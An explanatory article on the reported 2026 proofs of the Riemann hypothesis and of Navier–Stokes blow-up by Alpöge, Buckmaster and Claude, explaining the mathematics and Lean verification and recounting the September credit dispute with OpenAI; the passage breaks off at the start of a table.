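# The Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes proofs of November 2026 by Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Claude

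## What do the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem ask?

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture, now called the Riemann hypothesis, about a function that controls how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth under the equations of motion for fluids such as water. Both are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, announced in Paris on 24 May 2000, according to the institute's volume *Millennium Prize Problems*.

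On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. He released it as code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The same day he and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a proof that a three-dimensional flow can break down without an outside force. In September OpenAI had published a proof of breakdown with an outside force.

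### The zeta function and its zeros

For any number s greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

At s = 2 the total is π²/6, about 1.645. At s = 1 there is no total, because the partial sums grow past any limit. Leonhard Euler discovered in the eighteenth century that the same function is also a product, with one factor for each prime:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2^(−s)) × 1/(1 − 3^(−s)) × 1/(1 − 5^(−s)) × …

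The sum and the product agree because each whole number breaks down into primes in only one way. The factor for 2 expands into 1 + 1/2^s + 1/4^s + 1/8^s + …, and the factor for 3 into 1 + 1/3^s + 1/9^s + …. The product of these two factors contains 1/n^s once for every n built from 2s and 3s alone: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12 and so on. When the factors for all the primes are included, 1/n^s appears exactly once for every whole number n. Because this sum over all whole numbers equals a product over the primes alone, the properties of ζ carry information about the primes.

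Riemann let s be a complex number, a point in a plane with a real part (its horizontal position) and an imaginary part (its vertical position). *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) pictures each term of the sum as an arrow. The real part of s sets the arrow's length and the imaginary part sets its direction. Laid tip to tail, the arrows spiral in towards a single point, the value ζ(s). This works only where the real part of s is greater than 1, but there is exactly one way to extend the function to the rest of the plane while keeping it analytic, a strong form of smoothness. The Riemann hypothesis is about this extended function, which has a value everywhere except at s = 1.

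A zero of the function is a point s where ζ(s) = 0. The extended function has a zero at every negative even number. Mathematicians call these zeros trivial because they follow from a formula that relates ζ(s) to ζ(1 − s). All the other zeros have a real part between 0 and 1. The same formula makes them symmetric about the vertical line where the real part is 1/2, so any zero to the right of the line would be paired with one at the same height to the left. The Riemann hypothesis (RH) is the statement that no such pairs exist, which means that every non-trivial zero has real part 1/2.

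There was much evidence for the Riemann hypothesis before it was proved. Bombieri's *The Riemann Hypothesis*, the Clay institute's official description of the problem, reports a computation showing that the first 1.5 billion zeros lie on the line, and a theorem that more than 40% of all the non-trivial zeros do. Neither result could rule out a zero off the line higher up.

### What the zeros have to do with counting primes

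The function π(x) counts the primes up to x. Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed as a young man that π(x) is close to the logarithmic integral Li(x), the area under the curve 1/log t between 0 and x, where log is the natural logarithm. In effect, this approximation gives a number near t a 1/log t chance of being prime.

Riemann found a formula for the difference between the two. In it each non-trivial zero contributes a wave, and the real part of the zero determines how fast the wave grows: a zero with real part b gives a wave whose height grows roughly like x^b. Because of the symmetry about 1/2, a zero to the left of the line always brings one to the right, with a taller wave. The error is therefore smallest when every zero sits on the line. In the form that Bombieri gives, RH is equivalent to

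π(x) = Li(x) + O(√x log x),

where O(√x log x) stands for an error no larger than some fixed multiple of √x log x.

When x is a trillion, there are 37,607,912,018 primes up to x, and Li(x) is about 37,607,950,281, which is too high by 38,263. That error is far smaller than √x log x, which is about 27.6 million, itself less than 0.1% of the number of primes. A zero with real part 3/4 would force recurring errors that grow almost as fast as x^(3/4), which is a billion when x is a trillion. Bombieri wrote that a failure of RH would "create havoc in the distribution of prime numbers". The bound RH gives can't be improved much, because John Littlewood proved that the error swings in both directions by amounts not far short of √x.

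### The generalized and extended hypotheses

The zeta function has many relatives. In 1837 Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet proved that an arithmetic progression such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … contains infinitely many primes, provided that its starting number and its step have no common factor. For this he used what are now known as Dirichlet L-functions. Each one comes from a Dirichlet character, a rule χ that attaches a complex number χ(n) to every whole number n. The value depends only on the remainder when n is divided by some fixed N, it is 0 exactly when n and N share a factor, and χ(mn) is always χ(m) times χ(n). The L-function is then

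L(s, χ) = χ(1)/1^s + χ(2)/2^s + χ(3)/3^s + …,

extended to the rest of the plane as ζ is.

For N = 4, for example, one character is 1 on numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, −1 on numbers that leave remainder 3, and 0 on even numbers. Its L-function is 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …. The character is 1 at the primes 5, 13, 17, … and −1 at the primes 3, 7, 11, …, so its L-function contains information about each group that ζ alone does not.

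The generalized Riemann hypothesis (GRH) is the same claim for all of these functions. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of Alpöge's code, states the version proved there: for every Dirichlet character χ, if L(s, χ) = 0 and the real part of s is strictly between 0 and 1, then that real part is 1/2. The word "strictly" excludes zeros with real part exactly 0. An L-function can have infinitely many of these when its character is a copy of one with a smaller N, with some values replaced by 0. GRH includes RH because the character that equals 1 everywhere gives the zeta function. It also extends the accuracy of the prime count to arithmetic progressions: the primes up to x divide evenly among the permitted remainders, with an error only slightly larger than √x.

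The extended Riemann hypothesis is broader still and concerns number fields. A number field is a system of numbers made by adding roots of polynomials, such as the square root of −1 or the cube root of 2, to the fractions. Each number field has its own zeta function, called the Dedekind zeta function, and the extended hypothesis says that the non-trivial zeros of all these functions lie on the same line. GRH already covers some fields, such as the one made with the square root of −1, whose Dedekind zeta function is ζ(s) times the L-function of the character with N = 4 above. GRH does not cover the field made with the cube root of 2, because its Dedekind zeta function has a factor that is not a Dirichlet L-function. Alpöge's proof covers RH and GRH. He expects the method to give the extended hypothesis as well, but has not released a proof of it.

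### The equations of a moving fluid

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to each small piece of a fluid. The unknowns are the velocity u, an arrow at each point of space and each moment of time, and the pressure p. In the form that Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, uses for the Clay problem, with the terms slightly rearranged, an incompressible fluid obeys

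∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

div u = 0

The left-hand side is the acceleration, and the right-hand side collects the forces:

- ∂u/∂t is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point.
- (u·∇)u is the change a piece of fluid undergoes because it moves to a place where the velocity is different. Double the velocity everywhere and this term quadruples. Most of the difficulty of the equations comes from it.
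- νΔu is internal friction. The symbol Δ compares the velocity at a point with the average around it, and friction pulls the one towards the other. The number ν, the viscosity, is larger for honey than for water.
- −∇p is the push from high pressure towards low pressure.
- f is an outside force, such as gravity.

The second equation, div u = 0, means that the fluid is incompressible, so as much fluid enters any region as leaves it. Setting ν to zero removes the friction and gives the Euler equations. Whether their solutions stay smooth is also an important question, but the Clay Institute did not put it on its list.

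A smooth function has derivatives of every order, so it has no jumps, corners or infinite values. Fefferman asks for a velocity and a pressure that are smooth at every point and at every time from the start. If the fluid fills all of space, the initial velocity must also decay faster than any inverse power of the distance, and the kinetic energy must stay below a fixed limit. These conditions exclude solutions that break down only because of something coming in from infinity.

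A smooth solution exists from any such start for at least a short time. If it does not stay smooth forever, the time at which it stops being smooth is called the blow-up time. For the Navier–Stokes equations, the velocity becomes unbounded as that time approaches.

A much simpler equation shows how this can happen. Suppose a quantity y starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square, dy/dt = y². The solution is y = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. With damping, the equation might be dy/dt = y² − y. If y then starts at 1/2, it decays to zero, but if it starts at 2, it still becomes infinite, at about t = 0.69. Viscosity has a similar damping effect in fluids, and if the initial velocity is small enough, the solution stays smooth for ever.

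Without an outside force, the total kinetic energy of a fluid cannot grow, so the velocity can become infinite only if the motion concentrates into smaller and smaller regions. Olga Ladyzhenskaya proved that in two dimensions the velocity always stays finite. In three dimensions, a flow can also stretch a vortex and make it spin faster, which is impossible in two dimensions.

### Why the outside force matters

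Blow-up can be trivially easy to arrange when an outside force f is allowed. One can choose any incompressible flow whose velocity becomes infinite at some moment, put it into the equation, and define f as whatever makes the two sides balance. The flow is then a solution, but f will usually become infinite too, and it is unsurprising that an infinite force produces an infinite velocity.

The Clay problem therefore requires the force to be smooth at all times, including the moment when the flow becomes singular. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a strategy for this, which Tao (2026) describes in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, a blog post on related equations. The strategy adds corrections to the flow at finer and finer scales. Each correction makes the flow more singular near the blow-up time but changes the force only very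 slightly. In the unforced problem f is zero, so the force cannot absorb even a small remainder, and the fluid's own motion has to produce the singularity.

### The four Clay statements

The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem lists four statements, and a proof of any one counts as a solution. Fefferman explained that the choice was meant to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem".

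| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | What has to be proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every smooth start leads to a solution that is smooth for all time |
| B | Space divided into identical cubes, with the same flow in each | None | The same as A |
| C | All of three-dimensional space | A smooth force is permitted | For some smooth start and some smooth force, no solution is smooth for all time |
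| D | Space divided into identical cubes, with the same flow in each | A smooth force is permitted | The same as C |

C is weaker than the negation of A. Zero counts as a smooth force, so an example of unforced blow-up in the whole of space, from a starting flow that meets the conditions, would prove C and disprove A. An example that needs a force proves C but leaves A undecided. A and C could in principle both have been true, if unforced flows always stayed smooth but some forced flows did not.

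The two Navier–Stokes proofs of 2026 differ in whether a force acts on the fluid. The flow in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* starts from rest and would stay at rest without a force, so the force is essential, and the result answers C. Alpöge and Buckmaster's November proof is about the unforced case.

The exact wording of such statements matters, and even the official one needed a correction. A note at the end of Fefferman's text adds that in the version with identical cubes, the pressure must also be the same in each cube. Without that condition, the pressure could rise steadily from one cube to the next and push the whole fluid in one direction. That amounts to an outside force, which the problem is supposed to exclude.

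### What a Lean proof is

No mathematician can check every result their work relies on, so in practice they trust papers by people they know or in journals they respect. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck" and presents Lean as a way around it. A proof written in Lean has to spell out every step in a form that a program can check.

Here is a small theorem in Lean. It states that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true.

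```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) :
    p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first two lines state the theorem. They name it, introduce p and q as propositions, and give the claim, where ∧ means "and" and → means "implies". The third line is the proof. It names the assumption h and builds the conclusion from the right half of h followed by the left half. If the halves were in the wrong order, Lean would report an error, because the result would prove "p and q" where the statement requires "q and p".

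Larger proofs work in the same way but use definitions and theorems that other people have already written. Most of these are in Mathlib, a shared library that Lean users maintain. Mathlib had a definition called `RiemannHypothesis` well before anyone had a proof. The definition only gives the statement a name. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns beginners that naming a statement does not prove it, since Lean will let a user define and name the statement 2 + 2 = 5.

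Lean's kernel is the program that decides whether a proof is valid. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes it as having only the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. The rest of the system can be large and can contain mistakes. Programs that search for proofs, and AI models that write them, can use any method, because the kernel still has to check whatever they produce. Other programmers have written independent kernels with separate code, so a bug in one is unlikely to be present in all of them.

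A proof also rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean's three standard axioms are, roughly, that two propositions are equal if each implies the other, that one can choose an element from any nonempty collection, and that when one groups objects by some relation, related objects land in the same group. Users can add other axioms, but if one is false, no proof that depends on it can be trusted. *Axioms*, in the Lean Language Reference, gives an example that adds a false statement as an axiom in one line and uses it in the next to prove that 2 = 5.

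In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. If it replaced the third line of the theorem above, Lean would still process the file, with a warning, and would record that the theorem depends on an axiom called `sorryAx`. That axiom can prove anything, so a finished proof must not depend on it. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem relies on, directly or indirectly. For a complete proof in ordinary mathematics, it should list no axioms beyond the standard three.

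When the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the code by the rules of Lean's logic. A reader who wants to know whether the theorem is true still needs to read the statement and the definitions behind it, because no kernel can check that the formal statement matches what people had in mind. The reader can skip the proof itself, which may run to millions of lines. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed with the same caution as deliberate attempts to deceive. For such proofs, it recommends writing the statement in a separate, trusted file and checking the proof with several independent kernels.

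David Loeffler's first formal version of the Riemann hypothesis could have been false for a reason that had nothing to do with primes. Functions in Mathlib generally have a value at every input, so Mathlib's zeta function has one even at s = 1, where the actual zeta function is undefined. That value is an accident of the definition. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) recount in *Formalizing Zeta and L-Functions in Lean* that the first version did not exclude s = 1. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg saw that if the value there happened to be 0, s = 1 would count as a zero off the critical line and make the formal statement false. A delicate calculation showed that the value is about −0.98, so the statement was sound.

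Loeffler and Stoll added that such slips could mislead people once AI systems began to search for proofs, since a system might prove a much easier statement that only looked like the famous one. Alpöge's proof used Mathlib's own statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof the day after he released it.

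## What happened between OpenAI and Alpöge and Buckmaster in September 2026?

On 7 September 2026, Alpöge and Buckmaster released proofs that three fluid equations simpler than Navier–Stokes can blow up under a smooth outside force. The next day, OpenAI released its proof of forced blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations. Alpöge and Buckmaster had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI had begun its own effort after hearing a rumour about their work. Buckmaster publicly asked whether OpenAI had drawn on their work, and OpenAI denied it.

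### The programme of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

All three of Alpöge and Buckmaster's proofs follow the strategy of ever finer corrections that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. Each correction is a small ripple with a much shorter wavelength than the last, and infinitely many of them fit in before the blow-up time. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa looked for blow-up through the force, a part of the equations that mathematicians had often overlooked, according to Scientific American.

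A ripple can be both low and steep. The wave A sin(λx), where λ is its frequency, has height A and a maximum slope of Aλ. If A is 0.001 and λ is a million, its maximum slope is 1,000. When each new ripple is lower but steeper than the last, the heights can have a finite sum while the slopes grow without bound.

The flow already present makes each ripple grow. At the scale of a tiny ripple, the older flow looks like a uniform shear or a uniform slope in temperature. Such a background can make the ripple grow at a rate proportional to its size, so the growth is exponential. At a rate of 100 per unit of time, a ripple grows 22,000-fold in a tenth of a unit. It then provides a steeper background than any before it, so the next ripple grows faster still. Each stage can therefore be shorter than the last, and infinitely many fit into a finite time. The stages don't interfere with one another because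 the ripples have little effect on the slower flow beneath them.

A force makes up whatever the equation lacks. Tao explains this with an abstract equation N(u) = f, where u is the flow, f is the force and N stands for all the other terms. If a slow flow u_lo needs the force f_lo, then adding a ripple u_hi requires the extra force

f_hi = N(u_lo + u_hi) − N(u_lo).

The ripple has to be chosen so that it nearly satisfies the equation by itself, which makes f_hi small. Exponential growth also helps, because a ripple that will grow by an enormous factor can start almost at zero, and the force that starts it can be just as small.

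A small force may still be rough. Differentiating a ripple of frequency λ multiplies its size by about λ. If every stage leaves behind a force of size λ^(−3), its second derivatives have size λ^(−1) and shrink as λ increases, but its fourth derivatives have size λ and grow without bound. For the total force to be smooth, the leftover forces must eventually shrink faster than any power of λ. This requires more correction terms at each successive stage, and the corrections must not disrupt the growth.

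In earlier results, the force mostly had only about one derivative. In *Blow-up for the incompressible 3D-Euler equations* (2023), Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa used a force that has first derivatives but need not have second ones. With F. Zheng, they used a similarly smooth force in *Finite time blow-up for the hypodissipative Navier Stokes equations* (2024), where "hypodissipative" means that the friction is weaker than in a real fluid. In 2025, Córdoba, Andrés Laín-Sanclemente and Martínez-Zoroa did the same for the Boussinesq equations, which describe a fluid with warm and cold regions under gravity. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa got a force with every derivative in space only for flow through a porous material. They expected that it could also be made smooth in time, but did not prove it.

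Mathematicians had also built examples of blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations with their full friction, but with far more singular forces. None of this work could settle statement C of the Clay problem, because none of the forces was jointly smooth in space and time.

### Three proofs with a smooth force

Alpöge and Buckmaster began with the porous-media equation, which describes fluid seeping through something like sand. Differences in density drive the flow, which in turn carries the density around. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, 2026) constructs a smooth starting state and a fully smooth force in two dimensions for which the slopes of both the density and the velocity become infinite at time 1. The density itself approaches a continuous limit.

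The construction depends on an exponent β. At each stage a ripple gets about 1/β² correction terms, and the new force is small in its first 1/(4β) − 10 derivatives, counting derivatives in space and time together. When β is 1/80, that means about 6,400 corrections for 10 derivatives, and when it is 1/160, about 25,600 corrections for 30. A smaller β also requires control of more derivatives of the flow built so far, so the construction halves β only once enough of them are under control. Since β tends to zero, any given derivative of the new force is small from some stage onwards. Another new step is to filter the finest detail out of the flow before adding the next ripple, so that derivatives are not lost from stage to stage. The filter causes an error, which goes into the force.

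The Boussinesq proof shows the growth more concretely. Alpöge and Buckmaster, in *Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing*, start with cold, heavy fluid above warm, light fluid. This arrangement is unstable, because fluid that moves up a little is warmer than its new surroundings and buoyancy pushes it further. A ripple has a temperature part, with amplitude Θ, and a vorticity part, with amplitude Ω, where vorticity measures how fast the fluid spins locally. Suppose the background temperature falls with height at a rate A, and the direction in which the ripple varies makes an angle φ with the vertical. In the simplest case the amplitudes obey

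dΘ/dt = (A sin φ / λ) Ω

dΩ/dt = (λ sin φ) Θ

The first equation describes how the ripple's motion carries the background temperature along. The second describes how horizontal temperature differences make the fluid spin. Each amplitude feeds the other, so both can grow exponentially at the rate √A sin φ. If A is 10,000 and φ is a right angle, the rate is 100, as in the example above.

The vorticity of a fully grown ripple would disturb the growth of the next one, so Alpöge and Buckmaster rotate the flow in a controlled way once the temperature part has grown. The rotation briefly reverses the sign in the second equation, which returns Ω to zero while Θ keeps most of its gain. They then hold the ripple so that it varies only in the vertical direction. This makes its sin φ zero, so both amplitudes stay constant and the next ripple can grow.

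The force is smooth because each ripple starts very small. At a stage where k derivatives have to be small, the ripple starts with a temperature amplitude of λ^(−k−6), so the force that switches it on remains tiny after k differentiations. The ripple then grows to λ^(−7/8), which gives it a slope of roughly λ^(1/8). Over the stages, k increases without limit, and the frequency λ increases far faster, each value being at least the 202nd power of the one before. In the limit the temperature stays bounded, but its slope and the vorticity do not.

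The third result concerns the three-dimensional Euler equations. The flow is symmetric about an axis and swirls around it, and the force is again smooth in space and time and confined to a fixed region. Tao wrote about the three proofs on 7 September and thought the method was very likely to extend to Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster said that he and Alpöge believed they already had the version with weakened friction, but they held it back because the Lean check had not finished.

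Buckmaster says progress was slow for most of a year, until he and Alpöge found proofs for Boussinesq and Euler on 15 August. They checked the proofs in Lean on 22 August. AI models did much of the work. For the porous-media paper, Alpöge and colleagues had Claude identify the key elements of the earlier proof and reproduce it. They also left much of the bookkeeping of constants to Claude and Codex. For Boussinesq, Alpöge and Buckmaster gave Claude ideas from their earlier work and tried out various forms of solution with it. They called the first write-up "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics", and the released paper uses a later, simpler argument. They say they generally put their intermediate write-ups into Codex, which became important in the dispute.

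### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's theorem covers every positive viscosity. For each one, there is a smooth force, acting in a bounded region for a limited time, and a flow that starts from rest and is smooth up to time 1. The flow stays inside a fixed region and its kinetic energy stays bounded, but its top speed grows without bound as time 1 approaches. So no smooth flow of bounded energy can exist for all time under the same force, which is statement C. A periodic version of the flow gives statement D.

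The flow is a vortex that contracts towards a point. Fluid spirals in towards a vertical axis and escapes along it, upwards and downwards. Moving inwards speeds up the rotation, because the fluid carries its angular momentum with it, while viscosity moves some of that momentum back out. If τ is the time left before blow-up, then up to constant factors the core of the vortex has

- radius τ^(1/2)
- height τ^(1/2 − h)
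- speed τ^(−1/2 − h)

where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. Take h = 0.005 and let τ fall from 1 to a millionth. The radius shrinks to a thousandth of what it was and the speed grows about 1,070-fold. The core's energy, roughly its volume times the square of its speed, falls to about 1/800. The core also becomes more elongated, though only by 7%. The small h is essential to the design, since the fluid makes more and more turns around the axis in the time that friction needs to act across the core.

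The core obeys the equations to a first approximation, but it has to join a calmer flow outside. In the ring between the two, the terms of the equations do not balance, and an outside force that balanced them would become infinite at time 1. OpenAI instead fills the ring with pulses, short-lived ripples that run all the way round the axis. A pulse's velocity averages to zero, but it can still transport momentum on average. In a suitable pulse, fluid moving outwards spins slightly faster than its surroundings, and fluid moving inwards spins slightly slower. Both movements carry angular momentum outwards, much as 1 × 1 and (−1) × (−1) are both positive. OpenAI uses two families of pulses, which transport angular and vertical momentum in different proportions. Together they supply the momentum transport needed to balance the equations in the ring.

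An exponentially small force starts each pulse. The shear of the vortex amplifies the pulse, and viscosity later damps it out once its wavelength is short enough. Further corrections cancel the remaining terms that would become infinite, and what is left over is the smooth force. The force is needed to set the fluid in motion, start the pulses and absorb small errors, but it does not drive the speed to infinity.

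This differs a good deal from the method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. They build an endless chain of ripples, each of which becomes part of the background for the next, whereas OpenAI uses a single vortex that contracts throughout while pulses come and go around it. OpenAI's paper lists 16 references, none of them to work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

OpenAI released a second proof on the same day, and that one is closer to them. *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* shows that the three-dimensional Euler equations can blow up from a smooth start with no force. At every stage a "parent" flow amplifies a wave, and the combined flow becomes the next parent. Since there is no force to add waves later, they must all be present from the beginning, so small that the initial flow is still smooth. OpenAI cites Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's forced results for Euler and for porous media, and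 notes that they too used one layer of vorticity to amplify a smaller one.

By 8 September the results for the four equations stood as follows.

| Equation | Earlier forced blow-up | Alpöge and Buckmaster, 7 September | OpenAI, 8 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porous media (2D) | Force smooth in space only | Smooth force (with Coiculescu) | None |
| Boussinesq (2D) | Force with about one derivative | Smooth force | None |
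| Euler (3D) | Force with about one derivative | Smooth force | No force |
| Navier–Stokes (3D) | Very singular force; with weakened friction, force with about one derivative | None released | Smooth force |

### How OpenAI's agents found it

According to OpenAI's announcement of 8 September, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. OpenAI describes the model as much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its strongest named model at the time. On 1 September, OpenAI staff heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Prompted by the rumours and the new model's results, they set it to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others.

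The model ran as many copies at once, each working as an agent. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Different groups got different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI suggested statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others. OpenAI also tried easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved the unforced Euler problem in about 50 hours.

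That success persuaded OpenAI's researchers that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler proof. They also used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group of agents and pass them to the others. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched to it. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once.

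The agents finished on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first one started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. The agents working on Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens (words or parts of words). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) described the proof, if it held up, as by far the most important an AI model had found.

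### The talks before the release

Buckmaster published his account of the talks together with the three papers. He quoted his first email in full and some of the replies.

At the start of September, a rumour that Claude had solved Navier–Stokes was already public. *The Navier-Stokes Week*, eChai Ventures' collection of social media posts, includes one in which Andrew Curran, who writes about AI, predicted that Anthropic would announce this and said the proof was out for expert review. He later said he had no independent information. Alpöge and Buckmaster had not solved Navier–Stokes at the time, and their collaboration was not an Anthropic project.

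On 3 September, Buckmaster emailed a prominent mathematician at OpenAI. A colleague had passed him the rumour, and Alpöge had received tips that information about their progress had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster warned that there was confusion about which problem had been solved, but did not name the problem. He described the work as a personal collaboration with no agreement behind it, and said that the paper and the Lean proof would appear shortly. The mathematician replied the same day that details would be useful "to avoid competing here", and offered computing power.

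**4 September.** OpenAI asked to meet that day. Buckmaster, who had suggested the following week, said so again.

On **Sunday 6 September**, OpenAI asked once more to talk, and Buckmaster agreed. He had two calls with OpenAI that afternoon, without Alpöge. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, joined both. Buckmaster learned that an internal model had proved forced blow-up for Navier–Stokes in about 100 pages. He says he was first told that the model had simply been given the problem statement. It came out during the calls that a team had been working on the problem and had started with easier ones, including Euler, and that Codex had written the prompt he was shown.

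Buckmaster reports two offers. Under the first, he and Alpöge would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post Navier–Stokes the next day. Under the second, once the Euler paper was out, Buckmaster alone would write a paper on the Navier–Stokes result, crediting it to the OpenAI model. He says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author, and also called it annoying that Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Buckmaster turned down both offers. When he said he would go public if OpenAI released its result this way, he was asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Alpöge later received a text proposing a private talk with Bubeck and questioning whether Buckmaster was being rational. Alpöge declined the talk.

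On 7 September, Alpöge and Buckmaster released their three results, weeks earlier than they had wanted. Buckmaster apologised for the quality of the papers. He said the Euler write-up could only be called "AI slop", and blamed outside pressure for the haste. He credited the basic idea to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal.

On **8 September**, OpenAI published its proofs and Bubeck gave his account on X. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, he denied trying to strip Alpöge of credit for his own work and apologised for one remark. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed him within the hour.

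### What the two sides dispute

Anyone can read the papers, the Lean files, the public statements and the email of 3 September as Buckmaster reproduced it. The only evidence of what people said on the calls comes from the accounts of those involved.

Both sides say that OpenAI's effort began after a rumour about Alpöge and Buckmaster. OpenAI says it only realised later whom the rumour was about, and that until the talks it believed they had solved Navier–Stokes. That fits what Curran had posted. Counting back 88 hours from 5 September gives a start on 1 September or early on the 2nd. If OpenAI's times are right, Buckmaster's email cannot have started the search. OpenAI's agents would also have been working on the problem already when its mathematician, who may not have known this, asked for details in order to avoid competing. How much anyone at OpenAI had heard about the pair's method remains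 unclear.

The word "forced" made Buckmaster suspicious, because he and Alpöge had quietly chosen to work on forced flows, he knew of almost nobody else doing so, and he did not think a model would arrive at that route within days from the problem statement alone. But the official problem description includes statements C and D, which allow a force, and OpenAI says it assigned all four statements. If so, some of its agents would have been working on forced blow-up without a tip. The agents also had internet access, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers had been online for years. Buckmaster's inference is therefore weaker than it looked on 6 September, when he had seen neither the proof nor OpenAI's description of the search.

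Little remains in dispute about how much people contributed. OpenAI's announcement confirms most of what Buckmaster says emerged on the call, including the easier problems, the use of Codex for prompts and the huge scale. It does not match the description he says he was first given, that the model had simply received the problem.

Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on his and Alpöge's Codex sessions or had access to them. He says he was told that the model did not look up user data, but got no answer about training. The Next Web reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told journalists that neither people nor AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem. OpenAI made a similar denial in its announcement, but added that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it considers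 this unlikely.

Fortune (2026) summed up the quarrel as an accusation that OpenAI had combed through user logs to steal the work. Buckmaster himself wrote only that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data. The differences between the proofs count against direct copying, at least for Navier–Stokes, but they cannot show whether the drafts had some small effect on the model's training. OpenAI says it does not know whether they did. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raised the wider problem that researchers need to know whether they can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

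OpenAI says it contacted Alpöge and Buckmaster to offer a joint announcement that would recognise their priority, and it has since recognised their priority on forced Euler. Buckmaster describes an attempt to cut Alpöge out. The two accounts may be partly about different papers. Bubeck's denial, as reported, concerns credit for Alpöge's own work, while the second offer Buckmaster describes concerned a paper on OpenAI's result. Even so, Buckmaster would have been an author of that paper and Alpöge would not, although neither had proved the theorem. In the end there was no agreement, but the results were released in the order set out in the first offer, with Euler one day and Navier–Stokes the next.

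### What followed by November

Mathematicians soon began to rework and extend OpenAI's proof. Lei and Ren (2026) completed a more readable account of the 166-page manuscript in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, and stressed that they claimed no original mathematics. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), which had appeared in September, covers the contracting vortex, and Part II explains the pulses.

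In *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) take any smooth flow, bring it to rest in a small region, and insert a shrunken copy of OpenAI's vortex there. The two flows do not interact because they do not touch. This shows that, for fluid starting from rest, there are forces that cause blow-up as close as one likes to any given smooth force. The result holds when closeness is measured using less than half a derivative of the force, and fails for stricter measures, which give more weight to fine detail.

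In September, Howlett's article *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* discussed the complaint that using a forced flow exploits a loophole in the prize rules. In October, another paper, *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026), removed the force from the porous-media problem, where Alpöge and Buckmaster had begun. In November, the references of *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (2026) still listed Alpöge and Buckmaster's Boussinesq and Euler papers as manuscripts.

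## What did Alpöge and Buckmaster post on 20 November 2026?

On Friday 20 November, ten weeks after the September dispute, three more proofs appeared. Alpöge and Buckmaster proved unforced blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations, and they proved it for the Euler equations with Matei Coiculescu, their co-author on the porous-media paper. Alpöge also released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Euler proof was a paper that a mathematician could read, while the Riemann proof was computer code with a four-page note.

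Terence Tao's blog post of the same day, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), listed the results in order of how "digested" they were, starting with the easiest to follow.

| Result | Authors | What they posted | Tao's view that day |
|---|---|---|---|
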